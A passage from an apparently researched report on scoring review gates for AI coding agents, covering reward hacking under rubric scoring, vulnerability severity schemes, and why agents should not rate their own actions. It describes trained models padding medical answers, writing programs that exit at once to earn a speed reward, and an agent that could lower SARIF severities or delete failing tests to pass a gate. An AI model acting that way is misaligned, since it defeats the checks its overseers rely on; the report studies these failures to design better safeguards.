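
Economists have studied this problem in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker who divides effort among several tasks for an employer who can measure some results better than others. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills being tested and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

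In a simple version of the model, a worker spends t₁ hours on one task and t₂ on another, and earns a₁ per hour on the first and a₂ per hour on the second through the measured results. The burden of the work on the worker, C(t₁ + t₂), depends only on the total hours. An extra hour is equally burdensome on either task, so the worker spends it on the better-paid one and will divide time between them only if a₁ = a₂. If the employer can't measure the second task, a₂ is zero, and any bonus for the first leads the worker to put all their effort into it. If the unmeasured task is essential and people will do some work without a bonus, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage.

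An employer can therefore encourage a task by paying more for it or by paying less for the tasks that compete with it. In a gate, removing the points for naming and layout should work much like raising the weight on safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that employers should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. Giving all the cosmetic findings to a formatter or a second agent would divide the work in a similar way.

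The comparison with agents is loose, because the theory concerns tasks that are hard to measure, whereas the safety check in the example is hard to satisfy. Security is often hard to measure too, since a scanner can miss flaws. A model in training also doesn't have limited working hours to divide between tasks. The closest equivalent to the effort a task takes is how rarely the model succeeds at it. Training can reinforce only what the model already does sometimes, and most models write tidy code far more often than they fix a subtle security flaw.

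### Additive and conjunctive scoring

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives formulas for both ways of scoring. Let s be 1 if the work meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and let w be the criterion's weight.

additive score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

A small rise in the chance of meeting criterion i raises the expected score by that rise times wᵢ divided by the total weight, regardless of how well the rest of the work turns out.

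Conjunctive scoring sorts the criteria into groups. A group's result, g, is the product of its criteria's results, so g is 1 only if the work meets every criterion in the group. The group's weight, W, is the sum of its criteria's weights.

conjunctive score = (W₁g₁ + W₂g₂ + … + Wₖgₖ) / (W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₖ)

If the criteria pass or fail independently, making one of them pass raises the expected score by its group's share of the weight times the probability that everything else in the group passes. An agent therefore gains almost nothing by meeting a criterion in a group that will probably fail anyway, but gains the group's whole weight by meeting the last unmet criterion.

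A third rule counts the cosmetic points only if the safety check passes. *CARE* (2026) describes a reward of this type, which drops to zero if a response breaks any hard constraint. The rule in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) is slightly more forgiving: the score drops to zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. For the 20-check gate, the formula would be:

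conditional score = safety result × (5 + cosmetic points) / 24

The table compares the three rules for an agent that passes the safety check 30% of the time and each cosmetic check 90% of the time.

| Scoring rule | Score if only safety fails | Score if only one cosmetic check fails | Gain if the chance of passing safety rises by 10 points | Gain if the chance of passing one cosmetic check rises by 10 points |
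|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 79% | 96% | 2.1 points | 0.4 points |
| All 20 checks in one conjunctive group | 0% | 0% | 1.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Conditional | 0% | 96% | 9.2 points | 0.1 points |

Putting all 20 checks in one conjunctive group stops a change with a security hole from passing, but it also penalizes a badly named variable as heavily as the hole. The incentive to improve the safety result rather than a cosmetic one is 5 to 1 under additive scoring, 3 to 1 under conjunctive scoring and about 74 to 1 under conditional scoring. If improving the safety result takes 20 times as much effort, only conditional scoring gives the agent more reward per unit of effort for working on safety.

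### Medical advice that scored higher and got worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to give medical advice using a common method called GRPO. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, a judge scored them against a checklist of up to 60 criteria, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely.

The researchers then scored the model in two ways. "Rubric coverage" is its score on criteria written for each question, much like those used in training. "Appropriateness" is its score on criteria that physicians wrote and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

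With additive scoring, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in verbose text. Two other judges, comparing answers without a rubric, preferred the untrained model's in 66% and 94% of the pairs they could decide. The size of the drop in appropriateness is less certain, because a judge from the same family as the training judge put it at 8 points instead of 28.

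The researchers saw the incentive before training, when they edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. They compared additive scoring, conjunctive grouping of the same criteria, and their own method, ProRubric. ProRubric rewrites each group as a short description ending with a "failure clause", which names something that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care.

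| Edit to the answer | Additive | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

A paraphrase with the same meaning changed each reward by about one point, so under additive scoring, deleting the key recommendation had almost no effect. Grouping stopped rewarding answers for merely naming things, but the deletion still didn't lower the reward much, perhaps because many of the groups had already failed and couldn't lose any more points.

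The researchers then trained models on different versions of the reward.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Additive | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Additive, with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Additive, reweighted | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

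Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Reweighting them recovered none, even though it tripled the weight of critical criteria and gave formatting and duplicate criteria a weight of zero. A team that tried to fix a mixed gate by adjusting its weights would be making much the same change. Formatting made up only 7% of the criteria, so removing it left many other easy points, such as for reminding a patient to stay hydrated. Taking cosmetic checks out of a score may therefore achieve little if the score still adds up other minor checks.

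All-or-nothing grouping wasn't essential either. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group reached 36.3, and having the judge read the whole checklist and give one overall score worked as well as ProRubric. None of these versions rewarded each criterion separately.

After training with ProRubric, the model still scored 17 points lower on appropriateness than it had before training. ProRubric adds up points across groups, so extra material continued to raise the score, and the answers averaged 9,800 characters. Training on example answers, without any reward, raised appropriateness to 66.3 and raised coverage about as much as ProRubric did, so none of the scoring rules was the best way to train the model for this task.

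These results don't transfer directly to code review. The physicians' criteria penalize unfocused answers as well as dangerous ones, so the decline reflects more than missed hazards. Results also varied by subject. On a broader appropriateness measure, additive training lowered scores by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue, but raised them by 16 in creative and practical writing. A combined score can push a model towards easy points, but the harm depends on the task and the rubric.

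### When a larger weight makes no difference

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports programming experiments that are closer to a code gate. Models earned one reward for a program that passed all its tests and another for one that ran quickly. To count as quick, a program had to finish in under 60 milliseconds in one version, which some correct programs could do, and in under 3 milliseconds in the other, which none could. The table shows the share of problems that Qwen3-4B solved in at least one of four attempts.

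| Training reward | 60 ms limit | 3 ms limit |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.9% | 45.9% |
| Correctness only | 59.3% | 59.3% |
| Correctness plus speed | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Speed counts only if the program is correct | 59.5% | 58.5% |

Adding the two rewards together made the model worse at programming than before training. With the 3-millisecond limit, it learned to write programs that exited immediately and solved nothing.

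Li and colleagues also tried unequal weights on mathematics problems, with 90% of the reward for a correct answer and 10% for one shorter than 200 tokens. Qwen3-4B trained this way solved 21% of the problems, compared with 63% when trained on correctness alone. When the 10% instead rewarded negative answers, right or wrong, the same weights did little harm to this model but ruined a smaller one.

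Giving a cosmetic check a small weight may not limit its influence, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each attempt's score and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts to close a security hole and all eight fail, but four of them are tidy. If tidiness is worth 0.1, four attempts score 0.1 and four score 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the tidy attempts end up at +1 and the untidy ones at −1. A tidiness weight of 0.5 or 0.001 would give the same result. On the hardest problems, where the model never succeeds at the serious task, it therefore learns only tidiness, and a smaller weight doesn't weaken that learning.

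Giving a mathematics reward only to answers that were both short and correct also failed, because Qwen3-4B learned to guess briefly and solved 22% of the problems. When correct answers of any length earned a reward, and brevity added to it, the model solved 58% and its answers were 44% shorter than with correctness alone. The last two rows of the 20-check table differ in a similar way. Cosmetic checks should add to the reward for safe work, but not be required for it.

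*GDPO* (2026) reports that models often concentrate on a much easier objective regardless of its weight, and that making the easy reward conditional on the hard one works better than giving the hard one a larger weight. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) found that equally weighted criteria can contribute unequal gains even when the judge correctly distinguishes met from unmet criteria, so a criterion's actual influence may differ from its written weight.

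A larger weight also doesn't help if the judge gives credit for missing work. In *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026), researchers deleted the content that the criteria required, yet one judge still credited 70% of those criteria and another credited 82%.

The collapse in Li and colleagues' experiments was probably more severe than a mixed code gate would cause. Brevity and extreme speed compete directly with solving the problem, whereas good formatting rarely makes code less secure. A gate that rewards both security and formatting might slow a model's progress on security without making its code worse.

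### Was the rubric simply incomplete?

A rival explanation is that these rubrics leave out important faults, so a model can write worse answers without losing points. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with a fairly accurate judge. Three stronger models then compared its answers with those of the untrained model. They preferred the trained model on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78% when they didn't.

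About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. The trained model's answers became more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational, and they trained only one model in each setting.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* allows a more direct comparison because it also added a criterion for answering the question, staying within its scope and suiting the person asking. The table shows appropriateness with and without that criterion.

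| Scoring rule | Original criteria | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| One overall score | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Both explanations seem partly right. Adding the criterion to the additive score gained 8.2 points, switching to ProRubric gained 10.8, and doing both gained 17.1. The test probably overstates the support for the incomplete-rubric explanation, since the new criterion covers almost exactly what the physicians' criteria measure. ProRubric's failure clauses also add requirements, so switching to it changes more than the scoring rule.

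So regrouping a code gate's checks can't protect against a danger that none of them covers. If no check detects that an agent has deleted a failing test, none of the three scoring rules will penalize the deletion.

### Leaving out criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) proposed a simpler remedy: leaving a random selection of criteria out of the reward at each training step. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time. They trained Qwen3-8B with a cheap judge and tracked the model's quality with a stronger one. Leaving out about half the criteria raised the average score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 on medical questions and from 50.4 to 57.4 on science questions. At least in medicine, the best score during training was almost the same with dropout (31.5) as without it (31.2), so the main benefit was a smaller decline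 afterwards.

Yang and colleagues also tested a training method that gives more weight to the criteria on which a model's attempts differ most. The model trained this way scored 27.0 on the medical questions, below the 28.2 from ordinary training, so reweighting again failed to help.

Dropout is poorly suited to a gate with only one safety check. In the 20-check gate, an agent can gain five points by passing the safety check or by passing five more cosmetic checks. If training leaves out each check half the time, the agent gets no credit for passing the safety check in half the steps, but gets no credit for the five cosmetic passes in only 3% of them. According to Yang and colleagues' analysis, dropout adds the most noise when a reward depends on a single heavily weighted criterion. A team could exempt the safety check from dropout, but cosmetic points could still make up for failing it.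 Li and colleagues tested dropout with one main reward and two easy ones, and found that models still exploited both easy rewards and became much less accurate.

### What conjunction costs

Conjunctive scoring gives a model little to learn from when most attempts fail. GRPO trains a model on score differences within a group of attempts, so eight attempts that all score zero provide no training signal. The table shows how often this would happen in the 20-check gate if the agent passes each cosmetic check 90% of the time.

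| Scoring rule | Chance of passing safety | Groups of eight that all score zero |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 checks in one conjunctive group | 30% | 72% |
| Conditional | 30% | 6% |
| Conditional | 2% | 85% |

When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged all of a question's criteria into one group, the answers within about two thirds of the answer groups received identical rewards. Even so, appropriateness was 36.9, about the same as for ordinary ProRubric, and coverage was only slightly lower, at 33.5 instead of 35.0.

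Developers can reduce the problem by starting with easier tasks or by giving partial credit for progress on safety, such as the number of attacks a fix blocks. With this partial credit, tidiness still can't make up for a security hole, but nine blocked attacks could make up for a tenth that works, so a gate for accepting changes should still require a fix to block all ten.

False alarms also add up when a group requires every check to pass. If each of 20 checks wrongly fails 2% of sound changes, and the errors are independent, the group will reject about a third of sound changes, compared with 2% if it contained only one safety check. A group that requires every check to pass should therefore be small and contain only accurate checks.

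### Revising until the gate passes

An agent that revises its work until a gate accepts it changes the work without changing the model. The agent usually makes a handful of attempts and can get written feedback on which checks failed. It may therefore never develop the habits that a model learns from thousands of rewarded attempts.

A combined score can still let dangerous work through, even if the agent has no preference for easy checks. Suppose the agent makes independent attempts, again passing the safety check 30% of the time and each cosmetic check 90% of the time, and the 20-check gate accepts the first attempt that reaches 75%. Nearly all attempts that close the security hole pass the gate, but so do 42% of those that leave it open. As a result, about half of the accepted changes contain the hole. If failing the safety check also blocks a change, none of the accepted changes fail that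 check, and the agent needs an average of 3.3 attempts instead of 1.7.

The edits to medical answers are a better guide to revision than the training results, because they show how a single change to an answer affects its score. An agent that saw only its total score, and kept any edit that raised it, would add names and terms without analysis. It could also delete the key recommendation and lose almost no points. A list of failed criteria would give it a better idea of what to fix.

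Using an additive score to choose among a few attempts may be fairly harmless. The example answers that raised appropriateness to 66.3 were each the best of six by rubric score. But they may have come from a stronger model, so the result doesn't show that the selection helped.

False findings are more dangerous when the agent can't pass without satisfying them. Under the additive rule, the agent can ignore a false safety finding, lose five points and still pass. If failing the safety check blocks a pass, the agent has to change sound code, find a way around the check or get someone to withdraw the finding. A model can also satisfy a check by abandoning the task, as with the programs that exited immediately to earn the speed reward.

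The agent therefore needs a way to dispute a blocking safety finding with evidence, and a person or a separate agent needs to decide the dispute. To measure the harm from false findings, a team could add false findings to the reviews of sound, thoroughly tested changes, let the agent revise until the changes pass the gate, and count the tests it breaks. For comparison, the team should also have the agent revise the same changes in response to harmless cosmetic findings, because any round of editing can introduce bugs.

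## Can severity be assigned reliably?

Separating safety-critical checks from cosmetic ones only helps if someone can tell which findings are serious. Most of the evidence comes from computer security, where teams learn of far more vulnerabilities than they can fix and have to rank them. Experienced assessors often assign the same vulnerability different severity levels, and a difference of one level can decide whether a gate blocks.

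### One vulnerability under four schemes

The public catalogue CVE gives each known vulnerability in released software a number. Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya (2026), in *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization*, report that it grows by about 212 entries a day. One entry, CVE-2025-68613, appeared on 19 December 2025 and describes a vulnerability in n8n, a program for automating office workflows. The vulnerability lets someone with an ordinary account run their own code on the n8n server.

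The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives a severity from 0 to 10. An assessor answers eight questions. Four cover how hard the attack is, three cover the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and one, called Scope, covers whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, set out the formulas that turn the answers into a score. When the damage doesn't spread, they are:

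exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges × user interaction

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

score = impact + exploitability, up to a maximum of 10

CVSS gives each answer a fixed numerical weight. For the n8n flaw, all three kinds of damage are rated "High", which has a weight of 0.56, so the impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or 5.87. The exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85, or 2.84. The total is 8.71, which CVSS rounds up to 8.8. If the damage spreads, a different impact formula gives 6.05, the weight for privileges rises from 0.62 to 0.68, and CVSS multiplies the total by 1.08, which brings the score to 9.9.

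SIRP's *CVE-2025-68613* page gives the flaw a CVSS score of 9.9, and ETECS's *CVE-2025-68613* page gives it 8.8. The two scores are based on the same answers except the one for Scope. CVSS classes scores from 7.0 to 8.9 as High and scores of 9.0 or higher as Critical, so that one answer raises the flaw from High to Critical.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. A machine-learning model recalculates it daily from data such as published attack code and online mentions. EPSS doesn't estimate how much damage an attack would do. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, found that the n8n flaw's EPSS probability rose from 3.5% a week after the flaw was published to 63.8% after 30 days.

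CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, maintains the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. US federal civilian agencies must fix each one by a set date. The list held 1,513 entries in February 2026, when the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) held 332,207. CISA added the n8n flaw to the KEV list on 11 March 2026.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree that ends in an action. CISA's version has four branching points: whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, how much control they would gain, and how much harm the attack would do to the organization's mission and the public. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes the four outcomes. "Track" means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and "Track*"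 adds closer monitoring. "Attend" involves supervisors and a faster fix, while "Act" involves leadership and a fix as soon as possible.

MITRE's *CVE-2025-68613* record contains CISA's first three answers for the n8n flaw: attackers are exploiting it, they can't easily automate the attack, and a successful attack gives them total control. The fourth answer depends on who runs the software. In CISA's tree, the outcome is Track for a server that only sends a club's newsletter, Attend for one that supports essential work, and Act if essential work can't continue without it.

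| Scheme | What it gives | Result for the n8n flaw |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | Severity | 8.8 (High) or 9.9 (Critical) |
| EPSS | Probability of exploitation within 30 days | 3.5%, then 63.8% |
| KEV | Whether attackers are known to have used it | Yes, from 11 March 2026 |
| SSVC | What to do | Track, Attend or Act |

EPSS and KEV cover only catalogued vulnerabilities. They can help a gate when an agent adds an outdated library, but they have no entry for a security hole in code the agent has just written. For new code, the gate has to rely on an assessment of the possible damage, which CVSS and SSVC leave to judgment.

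### How code scanners label findings

Many code scanners write their results in SARIF, a standard file format. Contrast Security's *How do Assess severities map to SARIF severities?* quotes the definitions of the format's four severity levels. An "error" is a serious problem, a "warning" is a problem, a "note" is a minor problem or an opportunity to improve the code, and "none" is for results to which severity doesn't apply. These definitions don't specify what makes a problem serious, so each scanner's developers decide.

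GitHub treats a rule's findings as warnings if the rule has no severity level, according to GitHub's *SARIF support for code scanning*. A gate that blocks only errors would therefore let a leaked password through if the rule that detects it had no level. SARIF files can give a rule's precision separately from its severity, and GitHub first lists the findings that are high on both.

Security findings can have a second label, from Low to Critical, which takes priority over the ordinary one. GitHub's *Code scanning alerts* explains how the company sets this label for CodeQL, its own scanner. For each rule, engineers collect the catalogued vulnerabilities that involve the type of weakness the rule detects, take the 75th percentile of their CVSS scores, and assign the result to the rule. The label therefore describes a type of flaw, and a database injection flaw gets the same level in an internal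 test tool as in a payment page.

Administrators can then choose which levels block a merge. The table combines the options in GitHub's *Set code scanning merge protection* and *Setting code quality thresholds for pull requests*.

| Type of finding | Levels that can block a merge |
|---|---|
| Ordinary scanner alerts | None; Errors; Errors and Warnings; All |
| Security alerts | None; Critical; High or higher; Medium or higher; All |
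| Code quality findings | Errors; Warnings and higher; Notes and higher; All |

On GitHub, administrators can't use AI-generated code quality findings as a threshold. Even a Critical alert doesn't block a merge if some of its lines are outside the change. If a scan produces more than 5,000 results, GitHub keeps only the 5,000 most severe, so a dangerous finding with too low a severity label could be dropped before anyone sees it.

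### How often do assessors disagree?

In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024) asked 196 people who used CVSS at work to rate real vulnerabilities and security weaknesses. Each person rated four of the eight examples. The researchers focused on three questions that experts had said were difficult.

| Question | Example | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Does the damage spread to other components? | Each of five vulnerabilities | About 60% no, 40% yes |
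| Does the attack come over the network? | A flaw in Google Chrome | About 70% network, 30% local |
| Does the attack come over the network? | A flaw in Adobe Acrobat | About 40% network, 60% local |
| Does the victim have to do anything? | Malicious code stored on a web page | 58% yes |

The official guidance contains answers to these questions, but about 30% of the participants had never read it. Those who consulted it while rating were more accurate, whereas years of experience with CVSS made no difference. One participant likened asking ten people about Scope to "10 coin tosses". Because the researchers picked difficult questions, assessors probably agree more on the rest of CVSS.

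Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same examples again. They changed the severity level in 51 of the 118 repeated ratings (43%), and 68% of them changed at least one. They raised the severity 27 times and lowered it 24 times, so they had not simply become stricter. Averaging several people's ratings would reduce this kind of random variation, but it wouldn't settle a disagreement about what Scope means.

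Most users seem to know that severity scores are inconsistent. Wunder and colleagues report that 85% found CVSS inconsistent but 80% still found it useful. Their detailed results differ slightly, with almost half calling scores inconsistent, a large majority agreeing that scores differ between raters, and three quarters calling the system useful. Participants valued having a common way to tell customers how serious a problem was, and an approximate score is enough for that. A gate with a fixed cut-off needs more precision. The disagreement about n8n changes the outcome if the gate blocks only Critical findings, but not if it blocks everything rated High or above.

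Hospitals have similar trouble with drug alerts. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* (Phansalkar, Desai and colleagues, 2013) found little overlap among the drug interactions that different commercial databases rated most significant. There was also no agreed number of severity levels. The Veterans Administration used two and the supplier First DataBank used three. The suppliers didn't know the patient's age, other illnesses or test results, so they rated each interaction for a generic patient, much as GitHub rates a type of flaw without knowing what the program does.

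Disagreement between different schemes is less worrying. Koscinski and colleagues compared four scoring systems, including CVSS, EPSS and SSVC, on 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities and found very little agreement. But a flaw can be severe and unlikely to attract attackers, so a high CVSS score and a low EPSS score can both be right. A team still has to choose which scheme decides what gets blocked, because switching schemes would affect which changes get through.

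### When too many findings share the top score

A team that can examine only a fixed number of vulnerabilities needs a scheme that distinguishes the worst from other serious ones. Martinuz and Ceravolo tested how well CVSS and EPSS do this on vulnerabilities published between 17 March and 31 December 2025. They reconstructed each vulnerability's scores as they stood 30 days after publication and selected the top 5% under each scheme (1,919 of 38,368). Then they counted how many of these were added to the KEV list in the next 180 days. They repeated the test on vulnerabilities published in the first three months of 2026.

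| | March to December 2025 | January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Places on each list | 1,919 | 758 |
| Places on the CVSS list filled from ties at 9.8 | 1,678 | 589 |
| Vulnerabilities later added to KEV | 40 | 11 |
| Captured by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| Captured by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Possible range for CVSS, depending on how ties break | 3 to 9 | 1 to 5 |

In the 2025 group, 3,743 vulnerabilities with a score of 9.8 tied for the last 1,678 places on the CVSS list. Martinuz and Ceravolo broke the tie by taking the earliest published, which has nothing to do with danger. Even the best possible choice among the tied vulnerabilities would have captured only nine of the 40, so EPSS's advantage that year didn't depend on the tie-break.

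CVSS captured one more case than EPSS in early 2026, but the tie-break may explain the difference. With ties broken at random, CVSS would have captured 2.6 cases on average, slightly fewer than EPSS's three. With only 11 cases, the result is weak evidence about which scheme is better.

Both schemes did better than picking 5% of the vulnerabilities at random, which would have captured about two of the 40 and fewer than one of the 11. But both lists missed 21 of the 40 and six of the 11. KEV is also incomplete, because attackers may use a vulnerability without anyone reporting it.

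CVSS measures severity, but the researchers counted later exploitation, so the test doesn't show that the CVSS scores were wrong. For example, the n8n flaw was on both lists a week after publication. By day 30, the researchers' rules had replaced its CVSS score of 9.9 with the NVD's 8.8, which took it off the CVSS list even though the flaw could do just as much damage as before. Its rising EPSS score kept it on the other list, and CISA added it to KEV 52 days later.

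Koscinski and colleagues found that fewer than 20% of the exploited vulnerabilities they examined had an EPSS probability above 50% at any time before they were added to KEV. A gate that blocked only vulnerabilities scored above 50% would have missed most of them, even if EPSS had ranked them fairly high.

### Severity inflation

Severity inflation happens when ratings drift upwards until the top level contains too many flaws to be useful. Assessors have an incentive to rate high, because people may blame them for the damage if they underrate a dangerous flaw, while overrating a minor one has little effect on them and delays someone else. A cautious scoring rule can also inflate ratings, even if assessors' judgments stay the same. GitHub's use of the 75th percentile, for instance, gives a typical flaw the score of a fairly bad one.

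A new version of a scoring system can also raise ratings. Hellsten and colleagues compared versions 2 and 3 of CVSS on 113 vulnerabilities in a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that hackers attacked in 2015. The median score rose from 5.8 under version 2 to 7.5 under version 3. Version 3 was meant to describe modern attacks more accurately, so some of the higher scores may be improvements. But a gate that blocked flaws scoring 7.0 or higher would have blocked more of the same flaws after the upgrade.

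Many vulnerabilities score near the top of the CVSS scale. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's 2025 group, 3,984 scored 9.8 or higher, about one in ten. SSVC was far more selective on the power network, where 621 of 659 records were rated Track and only two were rated Act, the top level. That makes the top level manageable, but it doesn't show that the right records were placed there.

Severity inflation would undo the benefit of a separate safety queue. In the earlier example, that queue held 19 blocks, nine of which were serious defects. If cautious labelling moved another 100 minor findings into it, serious defects would fall from 47% of the queue to under 8%.

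Control rooms in refineries and power stations have the same problem with alarms. Two industrial guides, ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191, set targets for how alarms should divide among priority levels, with only a small share at the top. Engineers set each alarm's priority in advance, based on the consequences of ignoring it and the time available to respond. If too many alarms are at the top level, the engineers review those decisions.

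A review gate could borrow the idea, but a limit on the share of top-level findings is easy to meet by accident. The 19 safety blocks in the example make up 4.5% of all 419 blocks. If the team added cosmetic checks that produced another 400 blocks, the share would fall to 2.3%, though the safety queue would be as long as before. A limit on the number of top-level findings per reviewer per day would avoid this. If that limit is exceeded, the team should review its rules, but the gate shouldn't downgrade the next finding, because several serious problems can occur on the same day.

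### The same command on different targets

The severity of an agent's actions is also hard to rate because the harm a command can do depends heavily on its target, such as which folder it deletes.

| Contents of the folder | Can anyone restore them? | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary files the agent made an hour ago | Yes, by running the program again | Low |
| Customers' documents, backed up last night | Mostly | Moderate to high |
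| Customers' documents, with no backup | No | Safety-critical |

A fixed rule that matches only the text of the command gives all three the same severity level. If the rule blocks them, most of what it blocks will probably be harmless clean-ups, but if it lets them run, it will eventually allow a disastrous command.

Fixed rules can take more into account. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) rates an action by whether the environment offers a way to undo it, whether it affects anyone besides the current user, and whether it gives someone lasting access or new powers. A program assigns a severity level from these facts, so the same facts always produce the same level. The highest level is for a series of increasingly severe actions, such as copying data out and then deleting the original. A gate that rated each action separately could miss such a series.

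The program still needs correct facts, so somebody has to record that a particular store keeps no old versions, and update the record when that changes. Rules based on the type of action also need information about the data involved. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) divides actions into 12 classes, from reading records to creating further agents. Judged by class of action alone, an unsupervised agent that can only read is less risky than an assistant that drafts bank transfers for one-click approval, but the paper adds that access to sensitive data can raise the read-only agent's risk considerably.

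A judge that reads the context can handle cases that nobody wrote a rule for. For example, it could open a script that an agent wants to run and find that the script deletes customer files. *CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark for robots and other agents that act in physical surroundings, provides some evidence that models can rank hazards sensibly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 each rated hazards from 1 to 10, and their rankings correlated at 0.94. People agreed with the combined ranking on 28 of 30 pairs of hazards. GPT-5.2 compared every pair from different levels and agreed on 84%.

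These results are encouraging but don't show that a judge can apply a blocking threshold. If one model rated every hazard two points higher than another, their rankings would match perfectly, but they would still block different actions. The comparisons left out pairs from the same level. A judge can also be wrong about the context, especially if its only description of the target comes from the agent.

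People can draw on knowledge that isn't written down, such as which spreadsheet the finance team relies on. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes that the head of the business unit score an agent's potential harm from 1 to 10 and that the chief risk officer or a delegate countersign. For example, a score of 1 is for looking up information, 5 is for advice that a person acts on, and 10 is for direct access to a trading system without human confirmation. The second signature should help correct individual errors, though two managers who want the agent in service may share a bias.

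Rating each action by hand is too slow. Wunder and colleagues found that a CVSS assessment typically took five minutes, and at that speed rating 10,000 agent actions would take more than 800 hours. But people can rate a few hundred databases, folders and accounts once and review the list when something changes.

This suggests that people should label each system by how much harm damage to it could cause. A program should then combine that label with what the action does, and treat damage to unlabelled systems as serious. A judge should examine cases where the program can't determine what a command will do. The judge may raise the severity level, but only a person, or a rule that a person has approved, may lower it.

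### Why the agent shouldn't rate its own work

An agent shouldn't set the severity level that decides whether the gate blocks its action, though its view of the severity can be informative because it knows what it was trying to do. If a lower rating means fewer blocks, the agent can pass by changing the label instead of the work. Training could reinforce this, as it does other easy routes to a reward. One of Wunder and colleagues' human participants did something similar, admitting to choosing an answer arbitrarily because it forced the score down to Low.

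An honest agent can also misjudge an action's severity because of the same mistake that led it to take the action. If it wrongly believes that it is connected to a test database, it will rate deleting a table as harmless, so the rating is wrong in exactly the cases the gate is meant to catch. Malicious text can cause both errors too. A web page that tricks an agent into sending out a file can include an instruction to describe the transfer as routine.

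An agent that can edit a results file in the SARIF format could change a finding's severity without touching the vulnerable code. The level on a finding overrides the level of its rule, so the agent could turn an error into a note. GitHub treats a security score of 0.0 as no security severity, so the agent could also remove a finding's security level by setting the score to 0.0. The gate should therefore run the scanner itself, somewhere the agent can't change the results, the rules or the labels on the targets.

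The agent can still submit evidence, such as proof that a backup exists, for the gate to verify. It can also request a higher severity level. If it rates an action as more dangerous than the gate does, it may have detected something the rules left out, and a person should review the action before it goes ahead.

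## Does separating checks by severity improve what people do?

The most direct evidence comes from hospitals, some of which sort their drug alerts by severity. In the one close comparison, doctors accepted 29% of alerts where they were sorted and 10% where they weren't. But at another hospital that sorts its alerts, doctors still overrode nearly nine in ten of the most severe, usually with good reason.

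Even a mild drug alert concerns possible harm to a patient, so these studies separate serious warnings from less serious ones. None of them tests warnings about something as trivial as spacing.

### Two hospitals with the same alerts

*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two teaching hospitals over a year from February 2004. Both used the same service to detect drugs that interact badly, and the researchers reviewed 71,350 of its alerts about adult inpatients. One hospital tiered the alerts by severity. The other made every alert interrupt the doctor, according to *Impact of Tiering on Inpatient DDI Alerts* (2007), a slide from a conference held by AHRQ, a US health agency.

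*Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level* (Paterno, 2006) describes how the tiers worked in 31 clinics in the same health system.

| Level | What the doctor had to do | Share of the clinics' alerts |
|---|---|---|
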